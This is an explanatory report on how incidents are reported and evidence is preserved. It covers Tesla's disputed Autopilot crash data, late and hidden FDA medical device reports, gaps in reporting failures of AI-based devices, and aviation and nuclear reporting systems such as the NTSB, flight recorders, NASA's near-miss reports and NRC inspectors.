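On 25 April 2019 a Tesla Model S with Autopilot on drove through a T-junction in Key Largo at about 60 mph and hit a parked car. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, who was standing nearby, and seriously injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo. The driver was reaching for his dropped phone and had his foot on the accelerator. Angulo and Benavides Leon's family sued Tesla in federal court in Miami.

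They asked for the "collision snapshot", a package of video and vehicle data that the car records around a crash. Tesla said it didn't have one. A Florida Highway Patrol investigator had already tried to get the car's data in 2019. According to the plaintiffs, a Tesla lawyer guided the wording of his request, and the company's answer left out the Autopilot data. The investigator also took the car's computers to a Tesla service centre, where a technician told him the data was corrupted.

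The plaintiffs' forensic experts later copied the Autopilot computer's memory. They recovered crash data and traces of the snapshot, including evidence that the car had uploaded it to Tesla within minutes and then deleted its own copy. Once the plaintiffs could show the file had existed, Tesla found it on its servers.

The plaintiffs accused Tesla of hiding or losing key evidence. Tesla's lawyers said the company had been clumsy but had honestly believed it didn't have the data. A large company can lose track of a file, and the audit shows that Tesla had trouble finding crashes in its own data for other reasons. But Tesla had good reason to search its servers thoroughly before saying it had nothing, because this file concerned a death, and the police and then the plaintiffs had asked for the crash data.

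The two sides also disagreed about what the data showed. The plaintiffs used it to argue that the car had detected obstacles ahead but had not warned the driver to take over. Tesla said the driver alone was at fault because he was speeding and had overridden Autopilot's speed control by pressing the accelerator.

On 1 August 2025 the jury found Tesla 33 percent responsible for the crash. It set compensatory damages at $129 million, of which Tesla's share was about $42.6 million, and added $200 million in punitive damages, bringing Tesla's total to about $243 million. Judge Beth Bloom refused to overturn the verdict in February 2026, and Tesla said it would appeal. The jury was deciding whether Autopilot was defectively designed and whether Tesla had given adequate warnings, so the damages weren't a penalty for the missing snapshot.

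The crash happened two years before NHTSA issued the Standing General Order. If a similar crash happened now, Tesla would have to file a report listing the data it had, as it did for the Batavia crash. If that list included video, Tesla would find it much harder to tell a victim's lawyer that no video existed. The list may help victims more than the report's narrative does, because Tesla leaves the list visible.

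### What the delays, redactions and dispute cost

The late reports mainly slow NHTSA down. The agency looks for several similar crashes that point to one fault, as it did with Avride's lane changes, and it can't connect crashes it doesn't know about. A batch of old reports also distorts the monthly counts if analysts sort them by filing date. A sudden rise in August after a quiet spring may only mean that Tesla fixed a search program. None of the audit documents shows that an earlier report would have prevented a particular death, but a delay of several months leaves other drivers using a system whose faults NHTSA might have spotted.

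Redaction does little to hinder NHTSA, but it matters more for the public because Tesla also advertises its own safety figures. In a June 2026 letter to NHTSA's head, Senator Markey's office (2026) accused the company of inflating FSD's apparent advantage, partly by comparing different kinds of crash. Readers of Tesla's figures can't use the redacted federal files to compare software versions or see how the crashes happened, so they lack the accounts that might support or contradict the company's favourable summary.

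Benavides Leon's family and Angulo waited more than six years after the Key Largo crash for a verdict. They needed experts who could read the damaged car's computer. If the crash had destroyed the computer, they would have had little evidence to counter Tesla's statement that there was no recording.

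## Medical devices: reports filed late or out of public view

April Strange, a 33-year-old from Illinois, bled to death in 2013 while a surgeon was removing a benign growth from her liver. The surgeon testified that a surgical stapler, which cuts tissue and seals it, had malfunctioned. Somebody had thrown the stapler away after the operation, so her family couldn't examine it, whereas the plaintiffs in the Tesla case could copy the damaged car's memory. The stapler's maker, Covidien, argued that Strange's husband couldn't prove a specific defect, and agreed to settle the family's claims for $250,000. Her case appears in KFF Health News' *Hidden FDA Reports Detail Harm Caused By Scores Of Medical Devices*, a 2019 investigation into reports that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) kept out of public view.

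For decades, the FDA has required manufacturers to report medical device failures, and it now receives more than a million reports a year from them. But many reports are late or contain little detail about what went wrong, and for about 20 years millions of reports went into a database that surgeons couldn't see.

### Who reports, and who decides

FDA's *Mandatory Reporting Requirements* gives these duties and deadlines, which run from the day the company or hospital becomes aware of the event:

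| Who reports | Death | Serious injury | Malfunction likely to cause either if it happened again |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manufacturer | To the FDA, 30 days | To the FDA, 30 days | To the FDA, 30 days |
| Importer | To the FDA and the manufacturer, 30 days | To the FDA and the manufacturer, 30 days | To the manufacturer, 30 days |
| Hospital, nursing home or clinic | To the FDA and the manufacturer, 10 work days | To the manufacturer, 10 work days | No duty |

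Manufacturers have only five work days to report an event if they need to act to prevent an unreasonable risk of substantial harm to public health, or if the FDA has asked for faster reports of that kind of event. Reporting is voluntary for doctors and patients.

With medical devices, the hospital is the operator and the manufacturer is the developer, and much of what the hospital knows reaches the FDA through the manufacturer. If a faulty pump injures a patient, the hospital tells the pump's manufacturer, which then has to tell the FDA. The hospital also sends the FDA a yearly summary of the deaths and serious injuries it has reported, which officials can compare with the manufacturer's reports, but they have no such list for malfunctions that hurt nobody.

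A manufacturer must report if its device "may have caused or contributed to" a death or serious injury. That threshold is low, but the manufacturer's own staff decide whether each complaint meets it, often without having examined the device. Manufacturers had evaluated the device for 37 percent of the 5.1 million reports filed between 2015 and 2019, according to *Tracking the Presence of Software as a Medical Device*.

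The reports go into a public database called MAUDE (Manufacturer and User Facility Device Experience). Manufacturers file more than 95 percent of them.

### The database surgeons couldn't see

Douglas Kwazneski was helping to remove an appendix in Pittsburgh when the surgical stapler locked up. He searched MAUDE, the FDA's public database of device reports, for similar failures and found nothing. He then surveyed leading surgeons, and more than two-thirds had experienced a stapler malfunction or knew a colleague who had.

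Manufacturers had been reporting surgical stapler failures to the FDA all along. In 2016, the agency's public database, MAUDE, received 84 reports of stapler injuries and malfunctions, while nearly 10,000 malfunction reports went into a separate internal database. A surgeon searching MAUDE could therefore see less than 1 percent of the stapler reports the FDA held for that year.

The separate database belonged to a programme called alternative summary reporting. Larry Kessler, a former FDA official, told KFF Health News that it began after scandals over under-reporting had led to criminal penalties for device companies. Thousands of reports were arriving every month, and about 15 people had to review them. Many of the reports were nearly identical, and Kessler called the work "mind-numbing". He proposed that companies with well-understood problems apply for an exemption and send a spreadsheet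 every quarter, half-year or year. A reviewer could then look for new problems or a sudden rise in old ones.

This was a sensible way to handle repetitive reports, but it didn't require secrecy. When the programme started in 2000, it covered a few devices and the FDA published the list. It later grew to about 100 devices, and in 2019 the agency declined to provide a complete list. Robert Califf, the FDA's deputy commissioner and then its commissioner between 2015 and 2017, said he had never heard of the programme. Christine Posin, a consultant to device companies, pointed out that sales representatives could show a doctor only the public reports, which made comparisons between products unreliable.

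Staplers lost their exemption in February 2019. The FDA announced the end of the whole programme that spring and released the old reports in June. KFF Health News' *Five Things We Found In The FDA's Hidden Device Database* counted 5.7 million incidents, while *FDA releases vast trove of hidden medical device injury and malfunction reports*, from the International Consortium of Investigative Journalists, gives more than 6 million. KFF counted each report number once, which may explain the difference.

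The released data partly support the FDA's defence that the programme was for familiar problems. Blood glucose meters accounted for 2.4 million incidents and dental implants for 2.1 million, together nearly four-fifths of the total. But the data also included almost half a million breast implant injuries and malfunctions, and more than 66,000 surgical stapler incidents. The FDA left out the codes describing what had happened to patients, so readers often couldn't tell how badly a failure had hurt someone.

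The database also contained reports of 176 deaths. Companies were supposed to report deaths publicly, except certain cardiac arrests in people with older heart-valve implants, but 59 of the deaths didn't qualify for that exception. KFF found that companies appeared to have revised the reports for only eight of these in later summaries. The FDA replied that ineligible deaths made up 0.001 percent of the reports, and that it had revoked some companies' exemptions over repeated ineligible reports.

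One of these deaths, in 2018, involved a Medtronic insulin pump that was hard to program or calibrate. Medtronic said it hadn't filed a public report because the alleged malfunction "did not cause or contribute to the patient death", which it attributed to a stroke and pneumonia. The company may be right, but its own staff made that judgement, and doctors couldn't question it until the FDA released the data.

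### Summary reports after 2019

Bulk reporting continued after alternative summary reporting ended. The FDA had created other exemptions, and in 2018 it opened a voluntary programme for reporting malfunctions that covered about 87 percent of device types.

| Route | What companies could combine | Example of one public report |
|---|---|---|
| Lawsuit exemption | Injuries alleged in court | Up to 1,175 patients with pelvic mesh, a surgical implant |
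| Registry exemption | Deaths and injuries found in medical societies' patient registries | Up to 347 deaths of patients with the MitraClip heart device |
| Voluntary summary programme | Malfunctions, reported quarterly | Many events, with a note giving the number |

There is a good reason to combine registry cases, because reporting them separately could count the same death twice and make a device look more dangerous than it is. Abbott, which makes the MitraClip, said it couldn't check for duplicates because the registry data had no patient identifiers. But someone who counts public reports without opening them will count 347 deaths as one, a far larger error than a few duplicates would cause.

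Some bulk reporting also continued without public notice. *Medical device makers have gotten worse at disclosing when their products harm* (Kenner, 2026) describes a study published in *The BMJ* that November, which found that manufacturers had come to rely more on summary reports, some of them under exemptions that the FDA never made public. In 57 percent of the summary reports, the company described an adverse event "without identified device or use problem". In 38 percent, it chose "insufficient information" for the device problem. Companies also wrongly marked 11 percent of the reports as covering a single event, which left nearly 12,000 events out of the totals.

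Those 12,000 events are about 1 percent of a year's reports. The missing descriptions are probably a bigger problem, because an analyst who knows only that a device failed 500 times can't look for a common cause.

### How late the reports were

*Late adverse event reporting from medical device manufacturers* (Everhart, Karaca-Mandic and colleagues, 2025) examined every initial manufacturer report that MAUDE received between September 2019 and December 2022. The 4,432,548 reports came from 3,028 manufacturers and covered 13,587 deaths, about 1.6 million injuries and 2.9 million malfunctions. For each report, the study compared the date the manufacturer said it had learned of the event with the date the FDA received the report.

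| Time from notice to report | Reports | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 30 days (on time) | 3,146,957 | 71.0% |
| 31 to 180 days | 197,606 | 4.5% |
| More than 180 days | 402,891 | 9.1% |
| Date missing or invalid | 685,094 | 15.5% |

About 600,000 reports were definitely late. BMJ Group, the journal's publisher, put the number of late reports at over 1.2 million in *Late adverse event reporting may prevent early detection of patient safety concerns*, but that includes the reports without a usable date. The share of late reports is therefore between 14 percent, if every undated report was on time, and 29 percent, if all of them were late. Among the reports with usable dates, it was 16 percent.

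The late reports included 1,004 deaths. Reports on riskier devices were late more often, at 22.4 percent of dated reports for the highest-risk class and 6.9 percent for the lowest. The figures may miss some late reports because MAUDE doesn't identify the urgent events that manufacturers had to report within five work days. A report of such an event filed on day 20 was counted as on time.

Three companies filed 54.8 percent of all the late reports. Becton Dickinson (BD) filed 25.2 percent, Medtronic 19.5 percent and Dentsply 10.1 percent (Schneider 2025, *Nearly one-third of device adverse event reports were late or missing data*). The FDA could therefore have pursued much of the problem with a few investigations.

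BD told the trade publication MedTech Dive that its reports came from a review that followed an inspection in March 2020, and weren't customer complaints it had held back. The review covered 2 million service records, some dating back to 2018. Tesla gave a similar explanation, that it had overlooked crashes in its own data. BD's account is plausible, because a technician can repair a pump without anyone asking whether the fault could have killed a patient.

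The researchers could identify late reports only because manufacturers had entered early dates for when they learned of the events. A manufacturer that found the same events while reviewing old records, and entered the date of the review instead, would have appeared to report on time. NHTSA can at least compare Tesla's filing dates with the dates of the crashes.

Some companies may have filed late because they wanted to verify an event first. Under the rule, though, manufacturers report what they know by the deadline and send a supplementary report when they learn more, as the regulatory affairs society RAPS explains.

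One glucose monitor accounted for 7 percent of the late reports, or about 42,000, and these are harder to explain innocently. Its manufacturer filed on-time reports steadily throughout the period but filed all the late ones in the month it recalled the device. The investigation behind the recall may have turned up the old cases, or the manufacturer may have known about them and waited. Either way, anyone checking the database before the recall would have seen a steady flow of reports and no sign that any were missing.

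Everhart and colleagues couldn't determine why companies were late or whether the delays had hurt anyone. They recommend that the FDA use its existing powers, which range from warning letters to criminal prosecution, and that someone regularly publish the names of the companies and devices with the most late reports. They also want the FDA to require a notification date on every electronic report, which would cost little and remove most of the uncertainty about where the share of late reports falls between 14 and 29 percent.

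### Harms that nobody reported

All of these figures describe reports that the FDA eventually received. Estimating how many it never received takes another source, such as hospital records.

A 2012 federal report identified harms to a sample of patients in October 2008 and checked how many were recorded in the hospitals' own incident-reporting systems. The patients were on Medicare, the US health insurance programme for older people. *FDA fails to protect Americans from medical device industry*, from the Washington think tank CEPR, gives the report's estimate as 14 percent. The figure suggests that a lot of information is lost before a manufacturer has to decide whether to report anything, but it isn't an estimate of MAUDE's coverage, because the sample included harms that had nothing to do with a device.

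Surveys of health workers also suggest that many adverse events involving devices go unreported. *A systematic review and meta-analysis of knowledge, attitude, and practice survey* pooled studies from different places and found that about 45 percent of health workers had encountered such an event (95 percent confidence interval, 35 to 56 percent), while about 17 percent had ever reported one (12 to 24 percent).

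Together, those averages suggest that fewer than four in ten workers who had seen an event had reported any. The share of events they reported could be much lower, since a nurse who saw ten and reported one would count as having reported. The estimate is rough because the two averages come from different sets of studies, whose results varied widely, and because people may misremember what they did.

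The FDA can't apply capture-recapture to these surveys because it has no list of the individual events to match against its own. It could use the method if it had a sample of hospital records that identified the device and the date.

### What the form misses about AI

By December 2025 the FDA had cleared or approved 1,357 devices that use AI. Researchers had evaluated only three of them on outcomes that matter directly to patients, such as deaths or hospital readmissions, according to *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes* (Lunde, 2026). Reports from hospitals therefore have to reveal problems that nobody looked for beforehand.

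Adverse event reports have so far revealed little about the algorithms in medical devices. Babic and colleagues reviewed about 950 AI devices and found that most of the reports involved two of them and had nothing to do with the AI, according to a summary by the device-development firm StarFish Medical. That could mean the algorithms rarely fail, but their failures are also easy to miss.

Suppose a program that reads chest scans misses a small tumour, and the radiologist agrees with its reading. The program doesn't crash or show an error message. A year later another doctor finds the tumour, now much larger, and nobody suspects the program. Even if somebody did, the hospital might not have kept the program's original output, and the manufacturer might have updated the software several times since.

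*Adverse Events in Robotic Surgery* lists the main fields of a MAUDE report as the device, the manufacturer, the type of event, the dates, and two free-text descriptions. None of these fields is specifically for the software version, the input or the algorithm's output. Manufacturers can include those details in the free text, but they can also leave them out and still fill in every field. The system also has no way to report drift, a gradual loss of accuracy as patients or equipment change, because MAUDE collects individual events and drift shows up as a pattern across thousands of cases.

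Companies also choose a code for the type of problem, and the most common is "Incorrect, Inadequate or Imprecise Result or Readings". It appears 161,618 times in FDA data for reports received between May and September 2026. "Computer Software Problem" appears 9,388 times, "Adverse Event Without Identified Device or Use Problem" 67,215 times, and a code meaning that no suitable code exists 14,605 times. A wrong answer from the chest-scan program could reasonably go under any of the four. An analyst looking for AI errors would have to search the reports under all four codes, including a very large number about devices without AI.

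The TruDi Navigation System is an example of how little one can conclude from report counts. It guides surgeons during sinus operations, and its manufacturer, Acclarent, added machine learning in 2021. In about three years before that, the FDA had received unconfirmed reports of seven malfunctions and one injury. *As AI enters the operating room, reports arise of botched surgeries*, a Reuters investigation from February 2026, says the FDA has received at least 100 unconfirmed reports of malfunctions and adverse events since the addition. Aaj TV's *AI-enhanced medical device faces scrutiny after injury reports* (2026) says at least ten patients were reportedly injured between late 2021 and November 2025.

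That is roughly nine times as many reports a year as before. The increase deserves an investigation, but as with the crash reports that lacked mileage, the count alone doesn't show that the AI made surgery more dangerous. An investigator would also need the number of operations and a record of what the software displayed when the surgeon made the mistake.

### What publication changed

The FDA had the stapler reports for nearly 20 years. One of its officials, S. Lori Brown, wrote about them in a surgical journal in 2004 and counted more than 5,100 in the programme's first 28 months. But the agency began its review of stapler safety soon after the 2019 press investigation, and by October 2021 it had moved staplers into a category with stricter oversight. The timing suggests that publicity influenced the agency more than the reports alone had.

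Manufacturers also seem to have responded. After the FDA published the hidden database, their applications for new products included stronger safety features and larger technological advances, according to UCLA Anderson Review's *How Medical Device Makers Reacted to Publication of a Once-Secret Database*. The FDA already had the data, so the new pressure probably came from doctors, patients, competitors and lawyers, who could now read it.

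In 2013 Marty Makary, then a professor at Johns Hopkins, said the small number of public injury reports about surgical robots was a sign of a "haphazard" system. Within months, the FDA let the robots' manufacturer report about 1,400 injuries alleged in lawsuits as a single entry. In March 2026 Makary, by then the FDA's commissioner, launched a public portal called the Adverse Event Monitoring System and promised "radical transparency". The FDA planned to move device reports there by the end of May. *FDA Adverse Event Monitoring System (AEMS)* (Chen, 2026) stated in June that the portal had replaced MAUDE, the FDA's existing database of device reports, but an FDA page from July said the agency was still implementing the new system.

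The portal should make the reports much easier to use. In *Adverse Events Centralized* (2026), Morgan Lewis, a law firm that advises device companies, expects the portal to draw graphs automatically and give access to device reports going back to 1986, whereas MAUDE's search covered about ten years. The firm warns its clients to expect more questions from patients' groups and lawyers.

However, the companies' reporting duties haven't changed. The FDA can publish a report within hours of receiving it, but the public still has to wait if the manufacturer files it six months late. Everhart and colleagues would rather have officials look for harm themselves, by recording each device's identification number in insurance claims and health records. An analyst could then notice that patients with one model of implant often needed a second operation, even if its manufacturer had reported nothing.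 For the chest-scan program, hospitals would also have to record which version analyzed each scan and the result.

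## Aviation and nuclear power: evidence the operator does not control

After the operation in which April Strange died, somebody threw away the surgical stapler. When a plane crashes, federal law requires the airline to preserve the wreckage for government investigators. Nuclear plants have government inspectors on site who can look at the machinery themselves. Companies in both industries still write incident reports, but officials also see evidence that the companies didn't select. This works very well for plane crashes, less well for near misses, and worst for faults that a manufacturer knows about before anything has gone wrong in the air.

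### From the accident to the public file

The NTSB, which alerted Ford to the Philadelphia crash, also investigates aviation accidents. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Notification and Reporting of Aircraft Accidents or Incidents and Overdue Aircraft* (1988) sets out an airline's duties to the NTSB. It defines an accident as a death, a serious injury or substantial damage to the aircraft between the time the first person boards for a flight and the time the last one gets off. The operator must notify the nearest NTSB office "immediately, and by the most expeditious means available".

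An aircraft operator must also report certain serious incidents, even if they hurt nobody. These include a fire in flight, a failure of the flight controls, an airliner landing on a taxiway, and a runway incursion (a plane or vehicle on a runway where it shouldn't be) that forces a crew to act at once to avoid a collision. The reporting rule therefore covers some near misses, though it isn't broader in every way. The man whose fingers the delivery robot broke wouldn't have counted as seriously injured unless he spent more than 48 hours in hospital, because the definition leaves out simple fractures of fingers.

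The first notice is short, listing the aircraft, the operator, the pilot, the time and place, the number of people killed or seriously hurt, and what happened "so far as is known". A written report on an accident is due within ten days, with a statement from each crew member who is well enough to write one. NHTSA gives carmakers only five days but relies much more on what they write.

Until the NTSB takes custody of the wreckage, the airline may move it only to free people, prevent further damage or protect the public. Before moving anything, it should sketch or photograph the original position if possible. It must also keep the recorders, the maintenance records, and its internal documents and memos about the accident. A similar rule would have covered Cruise's chat messages as well as its video.

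The NTSB has about 400 employees and investigates about 2,000 aviation accidents and incidents a year, plus about 500 accidents in other kinds of transport, according to NTSB's *The Party System*. It can't do all the technical work itself, so it lets outside organisations with expertise it needs join an investigation as "parties". These usually include the airline and the makers of the aircraft and engines, according to NTSB (2024) guidance. The aviation regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), is a party by law.

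A manufacturer's engineers may know more about a broken part than anyone at the NTSB, but their employer may be liable for it. The NTSB tries to use their knowledge without letting them decide the outcome. The manufacturer and other parties to the investigation may send technical staff, but not lawyers, to work under the NTSB's direction. These staff check the factual reports for accuracy, and the NTSB puts the reports in a public file called the docket. Their role then ends, and the NTSB analyses the facts and determines the cause alone. A party can still submit its own proposed findings, which also go in the docket.

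A party's engineer could still keep quiet about a damaging test result that nobody else knows to ask for. The main protection is that the other parties have different interests. An airline has a strong incentive to point out a manufacturer's design fault, as the manufacturer does to point out bad maintenance. The NTSB can also punish a party for breaking the rules. In June 2024 it cut off Boeing's access to information from one investigation after a Boeing executive discussed it with reporters, though the company remained a party.

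Almost every airliner accident in the United States is recorded, and the notification rule is only part of the reason. Air traffic controllers are watching the plane, fire crews meet it on the runway, and the passengers have phones. Airlines are also few compared with hospitals or car owners, and each could lose its FAA operating certificate for hiding a crash. Capture-recapture would add almost nothing here, because the airline, the airport and the newspapers would all list the same accidents. Accidents in small private planes are less certain to be recorded, since an owner may damage a wing on a remote airstrip with nobody watching.

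### What the recorders keep, and for how long

An airliner carries two "black boxes". The flight data recorder stores measurements such as altitude, airspeed and heading. According to Live Science's *What do black boxes on planes actually record?*, some record at least 88 measurements continuously for 25 hours. The cockpit voice recorder stores radio calls, the pilots' voices and other cockpit sounds, as NTSB's *Cockpit Voice Recorders (CVR) and Flight Data Recorders (FDR)* explains. Engine noise, warnings and the clicks of switches help investigators work out when things happened.

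When cockpit voice recorders came into use in 1966, they kept only the most recent 30 minutes of sound, and later models kept two hours. In a bad crash the plane loses power, so the recorder stops and the minutes before the crash are preserved. If the plane lands safely, the recorder keeps running until somebody switches it off, and within two hours it records over the incident. A two-hour recorder therefore preserves evidence of disasters much better than evidence of near misses.

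In July 2017 an Air Canada crew approaching San Francisco lined up with a taxiway instead of the runway beside it. The plane came down to 100 feet and flew over two aircraft on the taxiway before it climbed away. By the time Air Canada's officials understood how serious the incident was, the cockpit voice recorder had overwritten its audio of the approach. FAA's *25-Hour Cockpit Voice Recorder (CVR) Requirement, New Aircraft Production* (2026) says investigators had no direct evidence of how the pilots had made their decisions or what they thought they were looking at.

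The NTSB has since listed 22 investigations, from June 2019 to February 2025, that were hampered by overwritten audio. Ten were runway incursions. In three of those, the NTSB also learned of the event late, so incidents serious enough to require immediate notification aren't always reported immediately.

The FAA's new rule raises the minimum recording time for cockpit voice recorders from two hours to 25. It applies to airliners built since 16 May 2025, and a law requires older airliners to have the longer recorders by 16 May 2030, according to the FAA's *Requirements for Aircraft to be Equipped with 25-Hour Cockpit Voice Recorders (CVR)*. Europe had required 25 hours on large new aircraft since 2021. The FAA estimates that a 25-hour recorder costs at most $5,209 more than a two-hour one, so cost is a poor explanation for the US delay on new planes.

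After a crash, flight recorders prevent an airline from claiming, as a company can in Dye's model, that it has nothing to disclose. After a near miss, an airline whose cockpit voice recorder keeps only the last two hours of sound can truthfully say that the recording was overwritten, and investigators may not be able to tell whether someone deliberately delayed switching the recorder off.

### The door plug and the missing record

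On 5 January 2024, a door plug blew out of a nearly new Alaska Airlines Boeing 737-9 as the plane climbed through about 14,830 feet after leaving Portland, Oregon. A door plug is a panel that fills an opening some airlines use for an extra exit. Seven passengers and a flight attendant had minor injuries, and the crew landed safely.

NTSB's *In-Flight Separation of Left Mid Exit Door Plug, Alaska Airlines Flight 1282* (2025) reports that the flight data recorder kept 68 hours of data, including the whole flight, but the voice recorder kept running after the landing and recorded over the accident. Alaska's manual required crews to cut the voice recorder's power as soon as possible after an accident. Nobody did so in time, and the surviving sound began about 80 minutes after the door plug came off. The captain and a flight attendant had tried repeatedly to talk over the intercom and failed.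 Without the recording, the NTSB couldn't tell whether anything other than the noise had stopped them hearing each other.

The second gap was at Boeing's factory in Renton, Washington. Laboratory work on the recovered plug and the frame showed that four bolts were missing before Boeing delivered the plane. Workers had opened the plug in September 2023 so that a supplier could replace five faulty rivets next to it. They had to remove the bolts to open it, but nobody created the "removal record" that Boeing's procedures required, which would have listed the steps for putting everything back and the inspections to follow.

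The NTSB reconstructed much of the story from other records:

| Date in September 2023 | What the evidence shows |
|---|---|
| 17th | A production log entry says that staff must write a removal record before removing anything. |
| 18th, 7:00 a.m. | Another entry quotes the door team's manager: "door is being opened by mechanic." |
| 18th, 10:35 a.m. | The plug is open by this time. Badge records show that the manager and four members of the door team had entered the work area that morning. |
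| 19th, second shift | Somebody closes the plug without the bolts. No member of the door team is on duty. |
| 20th | Insulation goes over the area, hiding the empty bolt holes. |

The manager later said in a statement that he had no independent memory of asking anyone to open the plug. None of the workers who gave interviews or statements said they knew who had opened or closed it. NTSB chair Jennifer Homendy told senators in a March 2024 letter that Boeing's system had recorded over the factory's security video of the work.

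The missing record of the plug's removal helped to cause the accident and then made it harder to investigate. Before the insulation went in, an inspector checked the jobs that had paperwork, including the rivets, and approved the area. The inspector could not tell from the file that anyone had touched the plug, and the plane went on to make 154 flights.

This could easily have been a mistake. Boeing's instruction on removals ran to more than 50 pages, and more of it covered when a record wasn't necessary than when one was. Nobody on the door team that morning had ever opened a plug, and the one colleague who had was on leave. But some employees told the NTSB they were wary of speaking up because the company might see them as troublemakers, so somebody may know more than investigators heard. The NTSB planned a wider survey of Boeing's workers but abandoned it after a long strike because it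 thought the strike would distort the answers.

The FAA already had reports of the underlying problem. Between 2018 and 2023, 16 compliance cases had involved the same instruction for removing parts, and Boeing had disclosed nine of them voluntarily. Each time, Boeing promised corrections and the FAA accepted them, but workers kept removing parts without records. The NTSB found that the FAA's systems couldn't identify repeated faults of this kind. Fuller reporting by Boeing would have helped little if nobody at the agency could connect the reports.

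### What Boeing didn't tell regulators about the 737 MAX

Boeing had lost many experienced workers after two crashes grounded the 737 MAX, the same family as the Alaska plane. In those crashes, the important evidence was information Boeing had before the planes carried any passengers.

Boeing's 737 MAX had software called MCAS that automatically pushed the nose down if a sensor indicated that the nose was too high. An FAA group had to decide what training pilots needed for the new plane. In November 2016, two Boeing technical pilots discovered that MCAS could act at much lower speeds than the group believed. They concealed this from the group, according to the statement of facts that Boeing accepted in a January 2021 agreement with the Justice Department. The FAA therefore left MCAS out of its training report, and the pilots' manuals left it out too.

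On 29 October 2018, a faulty sensor made the MCAS software repeatedly push down the nose of a Lion Air plane until it crashed into the Java Sea, killing 189 people. Within days, divers recovered the flight data recorder, which showed the repeated nose-down commands. Boeing told airlines about MCAS in November. On 10 March 2019, the software repeatedly pushed down the nose of an Ethiopian Airlines plane, which crashed, killing 157 people.

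The recorder revealed in days something that the FAA's training group hadn't learned in nearly two years. But a recorder only stores what happens in flight, and the evidence that could have prevented the first crash was in engineers' test results and the technical pilots' messages. The NTSB can demand such material after an accident, but the FAA can ask for it beforehand only if it knows there is something to ask for.

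Boeing told the FAA about another fault only after the Lion Air crash. In 2017 it had realised that an alert meant to warn pilots when the plane's two angle sensors disagreed didn't work on most MAX aircraft. Its engineers judged that this didn't affect safety and planned to fix it in a later software update. The accident-notification rules didn't cover the broken alert, because nothing had happened in flight.

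Boeing agreed to pay more than $2.5 billion, most of it compensation to airlines. It is less clear who within the company was responsible. Boeing's admission blamed two technical pilots for deceiving the FAA, which served the interests of everyone above them. Prosecutors charged one of the pilots, Mark Forkner, but a jury acquitted him in 2022, and no trial examined what senior managers knew.

The evening before the first crash, the same Lion Air plane had a near miss. A different crew met the same fault and landed after switching off the motor that MCAS used. Indonesia's accident investigators found that the crew's entry in the maintenance log left out both the continuous stall warning and the procedure that had saved them. The mechanics and the next crew therefore didn't know about either.

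### Reports of near misses, collected by NASA

On 1 December 1974, the crew of a TWA flight approaching Dulles Airport near Washington misunderstood a clearance, descended too early and hit a mountain, killing everyone on board. Six weeks earlier, another airline's crew had made the same mistake and narrowly missed the same mountain. That airline warned its own pilots but had no system for warning pilots at other airlines.

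The FAA set up the Aviation Safety Reporting System, which opened in April 1976. NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026) explains that the FAA pays for the system but NASA runs it, because NASA neither enforces aviation rules nor investigates accidents. Pilots, controllers, mechanics and cabin crew can report anything they think was unsafe, including their own mistakes.

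According to NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing*, two analysts read each report within five working days, and one may phone the person who filed it to clarify details. NASA then cuts off the part with the person's name and returns it as a receipt. It removes any other identifying details, then destroys the original.

If the FAA later finds that the pilot broke a rule, the pilot can use the receipt to avoid a fine or suspension, though the finding itself may stand. This works only if the violation was inadvertent, the pilot sent the report within ten days of the violation or of learning about it, and the FAA hasn't found another violation by the same person in the past five years. Crimes and accidents get no protection. NASA forwards reports about them to the authorities instead of processing them, according to the FAA's *Business Rules*.

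The system generally receives more than 10,000 reports a month and has received over 2.3 million in total. In February 2026, a quieter month, 8,846 people reported:

| Who reported | Reports | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Airline and air-taxi pilots | 4,695 | 53% |
| Private and other general-aviation pilots | 1,418 | 16% |
| Flight attendants | 1,302 | 15% |
| Military and others | 672 | 8% |
| Air traffic controllers | 266 | 3% |
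| Mechanics | 260 | 3% |
| Dispatchers | 233 | 3% |

A single report can be enough to get a problem fixed, even if nobody knows how many pilots noticed it. In 2023, NASA's reporting system passed on a warning that two FAA charts disagreed about which direction planes should circle at a navigation beacon, and the FAA said it would correct them. NASA sent out 36 such alerts in February 2026, but it can't order anyone to act on them.

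The reports can't show how often something happens. *Nothing Mysterious About This Drone Report*, in Business Jet Traveler, notes that NASA includes this warning with its published sets of reports, because people choose whether to report and some have never heard of the system. The FAA says the data generally shouldn't be used to determine trends. The total fell by 39 percent between 2019 and 2020, from 107,879 to 65,656, and was back to 106,087 by 2023. There were far fewer flights during the pandemic, so the drop doesn't mean that flying became much safer.

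The public database is even more selective. Fewer than 20 percent of reports enter it, because NASA's analysts pick those they consider worth full analysis. They don't verify the accounts, and even senior pilots' estimates of how far a plane dropped in turbulence often differ considerably from the flight data recorder's measurements. To protect reporters' identities, NASA doesn't keep the original reports or the reporters' names, which makes later checks harder. The protection is probably worth it, because many of these people would report nothing if the FAA could identify them.

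NASA once tried to measure how often safety problems occur by having interviewers telephone a sample of pilots. In principle this avoids self-selection, because the interviewer chooses whom to ask. But a review by the National Academies, which advise the US government on science, found that substantial fractions of the answers were implausibly large, including reported flying hours. The sample also had too many pilots of large wide-body jets. The reviewers concluded that nobody should use the survey to measure rates or trends (Wood, 2009, *Safety survey yields unreliable data*). After half a century of collecting near-miss reports, US aviation has many examples but no reliable estimate of the share of near misses that get reported.

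### Nuclear power: a phone call, a report and a resident inspector

A US nuclear plant reports to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), first by telephone and then in writing. These were the main deadlines in 2025, when President Trump ordered the commission to revise its regulations:

| Deadline | Examples of what triggers it |
|---|---|
| As soon as possible, and within 1 hour, by phone | The plant declares an emergency. |
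| 4 hours, by phone | A safety system automatically shuts down a running reactor, or the plant plans a news release about an event affecting public health. |
| 8 hours, by phone | A barrier that contains radioactive material is seriously degraded, or something could have prevented a safety system from doing its job. |
| 60 days, in writing | Most of the above, and some operation outside the limits in the plant's licence. |

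The words "could have prevented" make this trigger much broader than one based on harm. If an operator discovers that a plant's emergency cooling would not have worked last month, it may have to report that even though nobody needed the cooling. The written licensee event report must describe the sequence of events, the causes, the possible safety consequences, the corrective action and any similar events at the same plant. The NRC publishes these reports.

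The NRC also stations resident inspectors at the plants. Its rules give them "immediate unfettered access", equivalent to an employee's, and forbid plant staff to warn each other that an inspector is coming. Inspectors can observe the control room, read the operators' log and watch a pump test, so the NRC can learn of a failure even if the plant does not report it.

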